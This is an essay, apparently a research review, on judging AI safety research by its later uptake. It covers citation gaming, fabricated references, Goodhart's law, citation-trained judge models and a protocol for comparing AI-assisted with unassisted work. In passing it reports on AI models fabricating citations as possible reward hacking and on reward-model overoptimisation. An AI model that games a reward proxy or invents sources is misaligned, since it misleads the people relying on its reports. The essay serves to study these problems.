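People may have left agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals and rational choice mean for an artificial agent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was the best-known institution in the field. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* argues that when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people assumed that every such approach was doomed. MIRI's declaration is some evidence for that conclusion, because its staff had tried harder than almost anybody, but it doesn't prove it. The commenter also blames MIRI's own failings, including poor organisation and too little engagement with earlier research. Neither side of this dispute is neutral, since the commenter had received support from MIRI and thinks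 the field's goals are essential. To settle it, an evaluator would have to find out which problems MIRI failed to solve and whether outsiders have since tried them with other methods.

Researchers can turn away from a method for several reasons at once, as with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Research has largely refuted the hope that SAEs would find a network's basic units, and linear probes have outperformed them at detecting known concepts such as harmful intent. Cost is also a concern, and Smith and colleagues suggested looking for much cheaper ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality. But SAEs remain useful for exploring data, so a single label such as "abandoned" would be misleading.

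When two explanations fit equally well, researchers can rebuild the method for a current model, as in the example of the hypothetical probe, to check whether the method itself has failed.

### Organised hindsight

People seldom revisit old work without a reason, so some groups schedule time for it. The LessWrong yearly review is the most relevant example for alignment. *Review AI Alignment posts*, an appeal for more reviewers, reports that members had nominated 88 alignment posts from 2021.

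In the discussion below, one sceptic predicts that reviewers would repeat familiar arguments about whether a line of work is worth doing, and would rarely catch technical errors. The sceptic first says that reviewers would need better judgement than the authors to fix these problems, then accepts someone else's point that they need only make different mistakes, but still doesn't expect them to find much. Another participant suggests that detailed reviews may be most useful soon after publication and broad ones two years later. That seems right, because a coding error does most damage early, while the importance of an idea becomes clearer with time.

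The sceptic in the discussion also says that any piece of alignment work is controversial except within a particular group of researchers. A vote therefore depends on which groups take part, and a group with many active members can win it. One participant proposes publishing the objections next to the result, which would show outsiders where the groups disagree.

LessWrong also displays forecasts of which posts will reach the top fifty in the review. At one point the forecast was 45% for *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and 9% for Sharkey's post on paradigms. These forecasts are available much sooner than the review, but they predict how people will vote, so they reflect any bias in the vote.

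NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, give test-of-time awards to papers they published about ten years earlier. Ten years is long enough for most fashions to pass, but too long to wait for most decisions about safety research. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", which appeared at NeurIPS in 2017, won't reach that age until 2027. The awards go to a handful of very successful papers, so they don't show how often ordinary work holds up, and forum posts aren't eligible. Committee members also know which papers became famous, so an award adds little to the evidence from a high citation count.

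Arb Research's yearly review covers far more than votes and awards do. The reviewers look at whole lines of research and keep track of some that didn't work out, which voters and award committees have little reason to do. They are outsiders to almost everything they cover, which makes them less likely to favour one school of thought. But they spent only about two hours on each entry, and they say they mostly capture work that is already easy to describe in a paper.

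| | LessWrong review | Test-of-time award | Arb Research's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Forum members | A conference committee | A small outside team |
| Usual delay | One to two years | About ten years | Under a year for recent work |
| What they judge | Nominated posts | A conference's old papers | Whole lines of research |
| Main weakness | Depends on who votes | Considers only famous successes in practice | Little time for each entry |

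A participant in *Conversation about paradigms*, another forum discussion, proposes testing hindsight by taking results that researchers now regard as progress and checking how highly those researchers rated them several years ago. A large change in ratings would show that early opinion was a poor guide to later opinion, but not that the later opinion was correct. Reviewers can help by naming the evidence that changed their minds, which for SAEs would include the comparisons with linear probes.

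## What happens when researchers are rewarded for uptake

The evidence linking citations to expert judgement comes from studies of researchers working under ordinary career incentives. If a funder renews safety grants for the teams whose work is used most, teams will have a new reason to pursue use for its own sake, and the link may weaken.

Rewarding researchers for uptake raises the concern behind Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, warned that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once people try to use it for control. People more often quote Strathern's later paraphrase: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

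### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, and a funder who relies on citation counts could encounter all four.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because an imperfect measure mixes what you want with noise. A funder who picks the ten most cited of 100 interpretability papers will get some good papers and some lucky ones, such as a paper that a popular newsletter happened to mention.

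In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds for ordinary cases no longer holds at extreme values. Among papers with 5 to 50 citations, the more cited ones may well be more careful. A paper with 5,000 citations may be a survey or a dataset that everyone in the field has to cite, and another thousand citations would be little evidence of more careful work.

Causal Goodhart arises when somebody raises the measure without affecting the goal. Suppose forum members summarise papers they think are good, and the summaries bring citations. A funder who pays for a summary of every grantee's paper will raise citation counts without improving any of the papers.

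In adversarial Goodhart, other people respond to the measure for their own ends, for instance by buying citations.

The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that regressional Goodhart doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful. The first objection is reasonable, because lucky papers get selected even when researchers don't know anyone is counting. For a funder, this is also a reason to keep the regressional category, since the error is present before any gaming begins.

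### How much selection by uptake can achieve

The size of the regressional effect is easy to calculate. Measure uptake and value in standard deviations from their averages, and suppose the two are jointly normal, which means roughly that both follow bell curves and that average value rises in a straight line with uptake. If their correlation is r, papers that are u standard deviations above average in uptake are on average r × u above average in value. The top tenth of a bell curve has a mean of 1.755, so

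average value of the most used tenth = 1.755r

| Correlation between uptake and value | Average value of the most used tenth, in standard deviations | Percentile of a paper with that value | Share of the most used tenth that is also in the top tenth by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 57th | 13% |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 64th | 17% |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 70th | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 81st | 32% |
| 1.0 | 1.76 | 96th | 100% |

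In the UK's research assessment, correlations between citations and expert scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Even at a correlation of 0.5, about two-thirds of the most used papers would not be among the most valuable. Choosing papers by uptake is still better than choosing at random, which would find 10% of the most valuable ones.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, because Bayesian reasoning corrects for it. Here the correction is to multiply a paper's lead in uptake by r when estimating its value. This prevents disappointment but doesn't change the ranking, so the funder would pick the same papers. It also requires knowing r, which nobody has measured for safety research.

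Rewarding uptake can lower r, the correlation between uptake and value. Suppose r starts at 0.5 and researchers then begin publicizing their papers. If the effect of publicity on uptake is unrelated to value and varies between papers as much as uptake did before, r falls to 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. The average value of the most used tenth of papers then drops from 0.88 to 0.62.

Assuming a bell curve may also be too optimistic. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of the law. If the errors have a much heavier tail than the goal does, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the highest scores. This matters because citation counts are heavy-tailed. Suppose 10 of 1,000 papers each gain a thousand citations for reasons unrelated to their value, and no other paper has more than 500.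 Those 10 will be the most cited, and on average they will be no better than the rest. Taking logarithms of the counts would not help, because it doesn't change the ranking.

### Documented gaming

The simplest way to raise a citation count is to cite your own work. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, tested this by using ChatGPT to write 20 articles on fake news, attributed to a fictional author at a fictional university. The articles cited only each other and other papers by the same author, and the researchers uploaded them to three preprint servers. Google Scholar credited the author with 380 citations and listed the author as the 36th most cited researcher on fake news. Some of the cited papers did not exist. One server deleted its copies after two weeks, but the citations stayed on Google Scholar.

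The team then bought 50 more citations for the same fictional author from a company that sells them. The citations came from five papers, two of which cited none of their listed references in the text. Sellers now offer packages of 10, 25 or 50 citations, according to ALPSP's *Citation manipulation is on the rise*.

Evaluators who grade each use by reading the citing sentences would catch much of this. Ibrahim and colleagues examined 50 papers that heavily cited five authors with suspicious records. In 18 of them, the author's work was listed in the references but never cited in the main text, so an evaluator would find no citing sentences to grade. Comparing databases is a less reliable check for safety research. In their peak years, the suspicious authors had 96% fewer citations on Scopus, a curated database, than on Google Scholar, compared with 43% fewer for similar authors. But an honest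 safety researcher cited mostly in preprints could also have far fewer citations on Scopus.

Rings of papers can also inflate citation counts, on a larger scale. Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, collected 2,988 papers from five suspicious accounts on ResearchGate, a social network for scientists. They found 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists, or about eight groups per 100 papers, compared with fewer than one per 100 in a collection of almost 35,000 physics papers. One author got 22 of 27 citations from these groups, and another got 224 of 436.

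The count of groups is uncertain because the team captured only about a quarter of the references and citations, so some lists that look identical might differ in the missing part. Being cited by such a group also doesn't prove that the cited author paid for the citation. In another case, described in Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles*, the researchers who gained most denied any involvement and said they had reported the fake articles themselves.

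Nobody knows how common manipulation is. Erdoğan and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 20,000 biomedical authors, which estimated that up to about 16% may have manipulated reference lists to some degree. None of these studies looked at AI safety. Crude fraud is probably less attractive there because the field is small and researchers tend to notice who cites them, but an automated citation count would still include manipulated citations.

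### References that nobody checked

AI writing tools have put references to papers that don't exist into the research literature. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in four large collections of papers. Some references match no known work only because of an error such as a garbled title, so the team measured how much the share of unmatched references had risen since chatbots became common. They estimate that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 invented references. About 79% of those in submissions to the preprint server arXiv got past its moderators. In biology preprints that were later published in journals, 85% of the unmatched references remained in the journal version.

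Fabricated references have quickly become more common. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) compares that rate, from the first seven weeks of the year, with one in 2,828 in 2023. AI papers contain them too. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented references that a detection company found in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with fabricated references at language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at a single conference in late 2025.

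Invented references do little to distort citation counts. They made up about 0.4% of references on arXiv in August 2025, and most of them cite a paper that doesn't exist, so no real paper gains a citation. The real references that AI systems suggest are a bigger concern for an evaluator. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, generated 274,000 references for 10,000 papers. Between 40% and 50% existed, and about 90% of those were among the most cited 10% of papers in their field. Zhao and colleagues looked at papers that contained invented references and found that the real references in them also leaned towards prominent authors. If many authors accept such suggestions, already famous papers will gain citations from people who never read them.

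AI models may pad their answers with sources for much the same reason that people pad reference lists. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared models that had only had their initial training on text with versions trained further to be useful. Asking for citations sharply increased fabricated citations in the further-trained models but not, overall, in the others. A simple scoring model based only on surface features of the citations rated the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, because they contained more citations. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking, meaning scoring well on a proxy while doing worse at what it stands for, is possible but unproven, because the models might just be following the instruction to cite something.

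### What honest researchers choose to work on

Rewarding uptake also affects researchers who would never buy a citation, mainly by changing which projects they choose. Papers on growing topics attract more citations, so researchers who can't tell which of two topics matters more have a reason to pick the busier one. They may then write the three-hundredth paper on jailbreaks before anyone writes the third on a neglected problem, even though the field would probably learn more from the latter.

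Researchers can also choose what to emphasise. Suppose a team runs 200 tests of a model, and in one of them the model threatens its user. A title about the threat and a title that gives the rate would both be true, but the first will attract more attention. If a field rewards that kind of title for several years, it will collect many memorable incidents but few reliable estimates of how often they happen.

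Benchmarks are an especially safe way to get citations, because researchers who report a score on one normally cite it. A benchmark that 50 teams use will normally get at least 50 citations, while a paper showing that it measures the wrong thing might get five. A team that wants citations will therefore favour tests that are quick to run and that measure failures common enough in today's models to give a clear spread of scores. Rare failures are harder to turn into a convenient test, even if they are more dangerous.

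Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives a general reason to expect this. If a school's measured results are half reading and half arithmetic, science and art count for nothing. Citation counts similarly leave out a private warning to a company, or a report that persuades other teams to abandon a dead end.

Rewarding adoption by companies would shift effort towards methods that also improve products. Researchers would have less reason to work on AI control, for example, which adds little to a product's usefulness.

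A mild reward for uptake could still do some good by encouraging researchers to release working code, write clear instructions and ask what other people need. More of that effort would help, since most of the popular safety benchmarks that Chu and colleagues tested didn't run as released. A stronger reward is more dangerous, because researchers run out of ways to improve their work and start trying to make it look more widely used than it is.

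### Training AI to please the citation count

Rewards for uptake are strongest when they are used to train AI systems. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to train one model to judge research and another to propose it. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and measure impact by citations.

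They started with 2.1 million papers posted on arXiv by the end of 2024. They paired papers from the same subcategory and about the same date, and labelled the more cited paper in each pair as better. They kept a pair only if the gap was at least 8 citations and at least 30% of the higher count, so they would keep a pair with 20 and 12 citations but drop one with 100 and 80. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics and 10% in computer science.

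The team then trained a language model, Scientific Judge, to read the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers and pick the one with more citations. For each pair, the model generates several chains of reasoning, each ending in an answer. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and training makes the model more likely to reason in the ways that scored above the average for that pair.

The best version was right on 82.7% of 1,000 new pairs of papers, up from 69.7% before training. To be counted as right, the model had to choose correctly with the two papers in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. But the test pairs were easier than many of the training pairs, with gaps of at least 32 citations and at least half the higher count. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% with no special training, so a strong general model could already predict nearly as well.

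Scientific Judge did equally well on papers from 2025, published after its training data ended. For pairs of submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, it also picked the one with the better review scores 88.5% of the time, although the team built those pairs from submissions with very high and very low scores.

In the last stage, a second model, Scientific Thinker, learned to propose ideas. It reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes several possible follow-up ideas. Scientific Judge compares every idea with every other, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

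reward = wins / (number of ideas − 1)

In a group of eight ideas, an idea that beats five of the other seven earns 5/7, or about 0.71. The team used a smaller version of Scientific Judge here, and it was right on 77.3% of the test pairs.

To test the result, Tong and colleagues asked three leading language models to vote on which ideas had more potential impact. The larger Scientific Thinker beat its untrained version for 81.5% of 200 papers. When the team repeated the training with a judge that had never learned from citation counts, the new model still won 73.0% of the time. Citations therefore account for only 8.5 of the 31.5 percentage points above an even split. On later papers, they account for 12.5 of 33.

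### If citations reward fashion

The effect of such training depends on why papers get cited. Suppose the paper on the hypothetical lie-detecting probe has 60 citations, and the paper showing that the probe misses confident lies has 8. If both came from the same subcategory and period, the pair would easily meet the team's criteria, and the paper with the false result would be labelled the better one. A judge trained on many such pairs would learn to prefer bold claims about detecting lies, and a model trained to score well with that judge would propose more probes. Neither stage tests whether a paper's claims are true, which is seldom clear from its abstract.

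A reward model can also learn a feature that is only correlated with quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to favour length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better. In research, the equivalent might be naming the year's most popular technique in the abstract. If people then write and cite the papers that the system proposes, those papers become training data for the next judge, which would learn the same preference more strongly.

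Tong and colleagues have a reasonable defence. Citing the philosopher David Hume, they argue that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and they treat citations as that verdict in science. They also paired papers by subject and date, which removes the crudest advantages. The improvement from training persisted, at 8 to 12 percentage points, when they compared papers linked to the same computer scientist or papers on closely matched topics. A model that had learned only which topics were popular or which authors were famous should have lost most of that improvement. The judge model also predicts reviewers' scores, so it has probably learned something that experts value.

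The judge also picked the paper with more online attention in 86.3% of pairs, as measured by Altmetric, which counts mentions in places such as social media and the news. The team treats this as evidence that the judgement generalises, while noting that Altmetric measures attention rather than quality. This result is harder to interpret because either merit or skill at writing exciting abstracts could raise citations, review scores and online attention.

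The team acknowledges that citations are imperfect feedback, that some influential papers gather them slowly, and that its controls can't remove every bias. Nobody has carried out the proposed ideas, so the only evidence that they are good is the votes of the language models, which could share the judge's preference for fashionable abstracts. The team recommends using such systems to assist human judgement rather than replace it.

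Researchers could easily reduce some of the uncertainty by showing the judge pairs of papers on similar topics where one result replicated and the other didn't. If the judge rated the failed results higher, a safety funder would know not to use it to rank proposals. Higher ratings for the results that replicated would be the first good sign that it had learned more than which papers become popular.

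### Safeguards and how they fail

Using several measures makes gaming harder, because a trick that raises one may not raise the others. Manheim warns that this fails if people can exploit all the measures in the same way. Suppose three measures each correlate at 0.3 with value. If value is the only thing they have in common, their average correlates at 0.48 with value. If they correlate at 0.8 with each other because publicity raises all three, that figure is only 0.32. Citations, downloads and forum mentions probably resemble the second case. Adding independent reimplementation as a measure would help more than adding a fourth count of attention.

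A funder can also keep the measures secret, or choose them after the work is finished. Researchers then have to aim at what they think the funder wants. But people can eventually work out secret measures by seeing whose grants are renewed, and in a field as small as AI safety, reviewers and applicants often know each other. Choosing measures afterwards also lets a funder justify favouring friends. A fairer version is to publish a list of possible measures in advance and draw some at random at the end, although a researcher may then lose a grant through an unlucky draw.

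Random audits give researchers a reason to be careful about everything, since they don't know what an auditor will read. If a funder checks one paper in ten, somebody who pads the citations in ten papers has a 65% chance that at least one gets checked. But audits only catch problems the auditor can recognise. Padding is easy to spot, but an auditor can't show that a researcher picked a crowded topic for the wrong reason. An auditor from the researcher's own school of thought may also share the assumption that makes a result look sound.

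The same audits could show whether the link between uptake and value is weakening, if experts score the sampled papers without seeing their citation counts. The sample would have to be large, because with 40 papers and a correlation near 0.5, the margin of error is about 0.24, too wide to detect a fall to 0.35.

Automatic screening can help direct audits. Ibrahim and colleagues propose an index equal to the largest number n for which n papers each cite a researcher at least n times. Very few of 900 randomly chosen researchers scored above 10, while the five suspicious authors scored between 23 and 45. Famous scientists can also score highly, but these bulk citations never made up more than a fifth of their total citations. Once sellers know about the index, they can spread the same citations over more papers.

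Rewarding uptake discourages researchers from refuting popular results, because refutations take work and often earn few citations. Giving credit for refutations corrects this bias, which is one of the worst that the reward creates. But rewarding failed replications encourages careless ones, because a badly run test is more likely to fail. It also encourages people to attack weak papers that nobody relies on. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, possibly untrue, in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Similarly, a research team could publish careless claims for its friends to refute. A funder can avoid most of these problems by paying for well-designed tests whatever their result, and by choosing for itself which results to test, from those that other people depend on most.

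Capping the reward for uptake at a modest level may also help. A grant could require three serious outside uses and give no extra credit for thirty, which would remove most of the reason to seek wide uptake. Manheim points out that people then treat the limit as a target and may relax once they reach it. The required uses also have to be hard to fake, because anyone could meet a requirement of ten citations by buying the smallest package of citations on sale.

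## Using later use to compare AI-assisted with unassisted research

AI-assisted research is research in which AI systems did a substantial part of the thinking, experiments or writing. A funder may have to decide whether it deserves as much money as unassisted research, and comparing how much other people use each seems a natural test. Several large studies have already compared their citations, though each used a different definition of assistance.

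In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) searched 41.3 million natural-science papers for ones that used AI as a research tool. Those papers received 98.7% more citations a year than the rest, but they covered a narrower range of topics, and scientists' engagement with one another was 22% lower. Most of the tools were older machine-learning methods, so the study provides little evidence about AI agents that propose and run experiments.

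Other studies look at AI use in writing papers. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined 69,209 health informatics papers. Those with signs of AI-assisted writing had fewer citations in total, largely because they were newer. In the first 24 months after publication, they had no fewer citations than the others. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matched 13,469 pairs of papers from PLoS and Nature Portfolio journals and found that the papers with more AI-modified text had roughly 17% more citations after a year. In computer science, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) found no consistent difference in AI use between highly cited and less-cited papers.

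Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that authors who use AI may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect citations. None of these studies covers safety research specifically. A funder who wants a better answer has to plan the comparison before the papers are cited.

### A protocol for the comparison

1. Fix the set of results in advance. The list should include every project that started, because a team that runs a hundred AI experiments and publishes the best five will look excellent. It should also count projects instead of papers, since AI makes it easier to write several papers about one project.

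2. Record the degree of AI assistance while the work is going on. Few authors report it afterwards. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that only 76 of 75,172 papers published since 2023 disclosed AI help with writing. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) found no paper that acknowledged using AI to generate citations, although all four conferences it studied required authors to acknowledge AI use. Detection software can't fill the gap, because it looks at wording. In tests reported in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, AI proofreading raised the estimated AI use of an abstract by about 1%, and full AI generation raised it to as much as 97%. If an AI agent did all the experiments and a person wrote them up, the paper would look unassisted. A useful record says whether a person or an AI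 proposed the idea, wrote the code, ran the experiments, interpreted the results and wrote the text.

3. Match each assisted project with an unassisted one on the same topic and from about the same date. The evaluator should avoid matching on anything that AI assistance could itself have changed. Zhang and colleagues matched papers on journal and team size, among other things. If AI lets three people do the work of five, or helps them get into a better journal, this kind of matching hides part of the benefit.

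4. Set checkpoints, for example at 6, 12, 24 and 36 months, and choose one of them as the main test. Four separate tests at the usual 5% level would give a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. The true figure is lower here because the later counts include the earlier ones, but it is still above 5%. For methods that others can run, 24 months is a sensible main checkpoint.

5. Grade the uses without knowing which group they belong to. Somebody other than the graders removes names and any mention of AI assistance, then mixes the two groups in random order. The graders apply the scale of uses, from background mention to reliance in a real system. At the end they guess the group for each use, and if they are right much more than half the time, they weren't really blind.

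6. State beforehand what would count as a difference and what the funder would do about it. If assisted projects cost a fifth as much, they may be worth funding even with half the use per project, so the rule should say how much less use is acceptable. A few citations are too low a bar. In Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2025), in *Project Rachel*, the researchers published more than ten AI-generated papers under an invented name between March and October 2025. Other authors cited the work, and the invented author received an invitation to review a paper.

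### How many papers it takes

Citation counts vary so much that small groups of papers can differ a lot by luck. The number of papers needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / (difference in average log citations)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so the test will report a difference 5% of the time when there is no real one. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

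The variance can come from *Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008). They found that normalised citation scores followed much the same curve in every field they examined. The natural logarithms of the scores form a bell curve with a variance of 1.3, so a paper one standard deviation above the middle has about three times as many citations as one in the middle.

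A doubling of citations is a difference of ln 2, or 0.693, so n = 2 × 7.85 × 1.3 / 0.480 = 42.5, which rounds up to 43 papers per group. Detecting a 25% rise, a difference of 0.223, requires 410 papers per group. The table also gives the number per group for other variances.

| Difference to detect | Variance 1.0 | Variance 1.3 | Variance 1.8 | Variance 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 33 | 43 | 59 | 154 |
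| 50% rise | 96 | 125 | 172 | 449 |
| 25% rise | 316 | 410 | 568 | 1,482 |

The variances for single fields in Radicchi and colleagues' data ranged from 1.0 to 1.8. *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) checked the claim on a larger scale and found quite a few fields that didn't fit. AI may be one of them. In Shrestha and colleagues' collection of papers on AI bias, the mean citation count was about ten times the median, which would imply a variance of about 4.7 if the counts followed the same type of curve. That is probably too high for a matched comparison, because the collection mixes old and new papers, but 1.3 may well be too low.

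Radicchi and colleagues also fitted their curve only to papers with at least a tenth of the average citations. Many safety papers will have no citations at the six-month checkpoint, so the formula is a poor guide then. Serious uses are rarer than citations, so comparing them usually takes even more papers.

A doubling of citations would be a large effect. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) reports that papers ranked highly by their own authors received about twice as many citations over roughly 16 months as those ranked low. A comparison with 43 papers per group could therefore detect an effect of AI assistance only if it were about as large as the difference between authors' favourite and least favourite submissions.

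There are enough safety papers to detect an effect of that size, but probably not a smaller one. One classification of papers by title and abstract counted 744 on AI safety at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2025, fewer than the 820 needed for two groups of 410. It also counted 657 interpretability papers from 2019 to 2026, which is plenty for two groups of 43 if enough of them were unassisted. It counted only nine on AI control and five on model organisms, too few conference papers to compare assisted with unassisted work statistically on those topics. ETO's broader collection is much larger, but nearly all of it predates serious AI assistance.

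Extra papers in one group only partly make up for a shortage in the other. With 30 unassisted papers and a variance of 1.3 in log citations, detecting a doubling of citations takes 73 assisted papers. With 21 unassisted papers, no number of assisted papers is enough. Good matching helps more. If the log citations of matched papers correlate at 0.3, the number of pairs needed falls from 43 to 30.

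Finding no significant difference in a small study does not show that the groups are equal. If two groups of 43 papers had the same average log citations, the 95% interval would still run from 38% fewer citations for the assisted papers to 62% more.

### What one adoption is worth

Adoption can still tell a funder something about a single result. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a result has a 20% chance of being valuable, and that companies adopt 30% of valuable results and 10% of the others within two years. Out of 100 such results, 20 are valuable and companies adopt 6 of them. Companies also adopt 8 of the other 80. The probability that an adopted result is valuable is therefore

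6 / (6 + 8) = 43%

and the probability that an unadopted one is valuable is

14 / (14 + 72) = 16%

Adoption more than doubles the funder's confidence, while two years without adoption hardly changes it. After two years, 14 of the 20 valuable results are still unadopted, and a funder who then dropped every unadopted line of research would lose them.

With the same rates, adoption is nearly useless for comparing groups. Even if assisted results were twice as likely to be valuable as unassisted ones (40% versus 20%), companies would adopt 18% of the assisted results and 14% of the unassisted ones. Detecting that gap with 80% power would take about 1,300 results per group.

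### The comparison group is disappearing

Researchers increasingly refuse to work without AI. When METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers, more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the estimated speed-up too low. Some may also have stayed away because METR had cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

Researchers who do safety research without AI will soon be unusual. They may be sceptical of AI, work under strict confidentiality rules, or study questions where AI is little help, and any of these could affect how much others use their work. It is more practical to compare degrees of assistance, such as projects where people designed the experiments and AI wrote the code with projects where AI did both. This comparison is about the extra assistance, which is often what a funder has to decide about.

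Using older papers as the unassisted group creates another problem because the literature is growing. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared authors who started using AI with similar authors who didn't. The adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv and by more on two other preprint servers. Feng and colleagues found that AI-assisted papers also list more references. If a field's output rose by 36% and its reference lists grew by 10%, its papers would make about 50% more citations in total. A paper from 2026 could then collect more citations than an equally good one from 2022, although the citations would also be spread over more papers.

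AI agents could add citations much faster than this. In the study by Chen and colleagues, each agent had to write a short paper with at least five references before testing a method, and the agents wrote 1,601 of these papers. If the team had posted them all as preprints, this one project would have produced at least 8,005 citations. Many would have gone to the same few papers, because 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy followed one published approach.

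Agents also weaken Hull's argument that people choose carefully what to build on because a bad choice wastes months of their work. An agent that builds on a faulty method may lose only a few dollars' worth of computing. Its choice of method is therefore weak evidence, but its logged test of whether the method worked is as good as anyone else's. Evaluators should note whether a person or an agent made each use, and give weight to an agent's use only when it comes with such a test.

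### AI systems that choose what to cite

Papers in both groups also compete for citations that AI systems help choose. In the experiment where six models replaced hidden citation sentences, Liu and colleagues found that the models picked papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the ones people had picked. The models also picked older papers, partly because the training of all six had ended before the citing papers came out. But they were less likely than people to cite authors close to the citing author's circle of collaborators, which could help outsiders.

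*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports a similar preference in ten models. The median real reference they gave had between 359 and 1,132 citations, while typical papers in the same fields had 50 to 100. That gap overstates the bias, because human authors also cite famous papers more than typical ones. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) found that models preferred highly cited papers but recommended papers with fewer citations than the field's important literature.

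Authors who use AI may not cite the way the models did in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted AI went on to cite work that was about four months younger and had 2.3% fewer citations, the opposite of what the experiment would suggest. Real authors can search for recent papers and reject suggestions they dislike, whereas the models in the experiment had to fill every gap. The bias probably depends on how much of the choice an author leaves to the AI, and Kusumegi and colleagues' data end in June 2024, when authors left much less of that choice to AI than they do now.

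Fame doesn't explain all of the models' preferences. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models from three companies the titles and abstracts of 30 papers at a time, drawn at random from 120 on one technical topic. They invented the authors' names, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts. Each model could cite at most ten of the 30. Each model gave between 23% and 30% of its citations to the twelve papers it cited most, compared with 15.6% expected from random choice. Models from different companies favoured much the same papers, and even the mixture of models that spread citations most evenly kept 55% of the concentration in excess of random choice.

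Eight human experts who did part of the same task showed no such concentration, but one of them did most of the work, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much experts in general agree. The experiment also doesn't show that the models' shared preference is bad, because they may all be choosing the more useful papers. Even so, ten citations chosen by AI systems are much less independent of each other than ten chosen by separate people.

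If all the papers in a comparison are new, a preference for famous papers should affect both groups about equally, but a preference for one group's kind of work would distort the comparison more. Alemohammad and colleagues also ran eight of the models for repeated rounds, adding the models' own papers to the pool each time. By the end, the 120 original papers made up 8.3% of the pool but received 15.6% of the citations. The added papers were short reviews and position pieces, which researchers would probably cite less too, so this result may not mean that AI systems prefer research by people.

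Gender bias could also skew the comparison if the teams in the two groups differ in gender makeup. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) found that GPT-4o chose too many papers by men even when men were in the minority, while Claude models mostly favoured whichever gender was in the majority. Instructions to be fair helped only slightly. Citations can also go uncounted because a database may fail to match a reference with a wrong title. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) found that AI systems got 92.7% of the details right when writing references to popular papers, but only 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, so the newest work is the most likely to be missed.

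All these biases affect passing mentions most. A comparison based on independent reimplementations is safer, though it has fewer uses to count.

### Results about AI that nobody uses any more

A comparison that starts today will reach its 24-month checkpoint when the AI systems in it are long out of date. Anthropic's two studies of automated researchers used different models only months apart, Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026 and Claude Opus 4.8 in August. A verdict in 2028 on the April agents would be mainly of historical interest.

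An evaluator can reduce this problem by starting a new group of projects every six months. Once the earliest group reaches 24 months, the evaluator can check whether early signs, such as an outside reimplementation by month six, predicted later use. If they did, the evaluator can rely on the same signs for newer groups. The link could weaken as research speeds up, so the evaluator should test it again with each new group.

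### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

These two studies are among the best available cases for trying the protocol, because the researchers measured so much at once. In the April study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. This stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure was

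performance gap recovered = (new method's score − weak model's score) / (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

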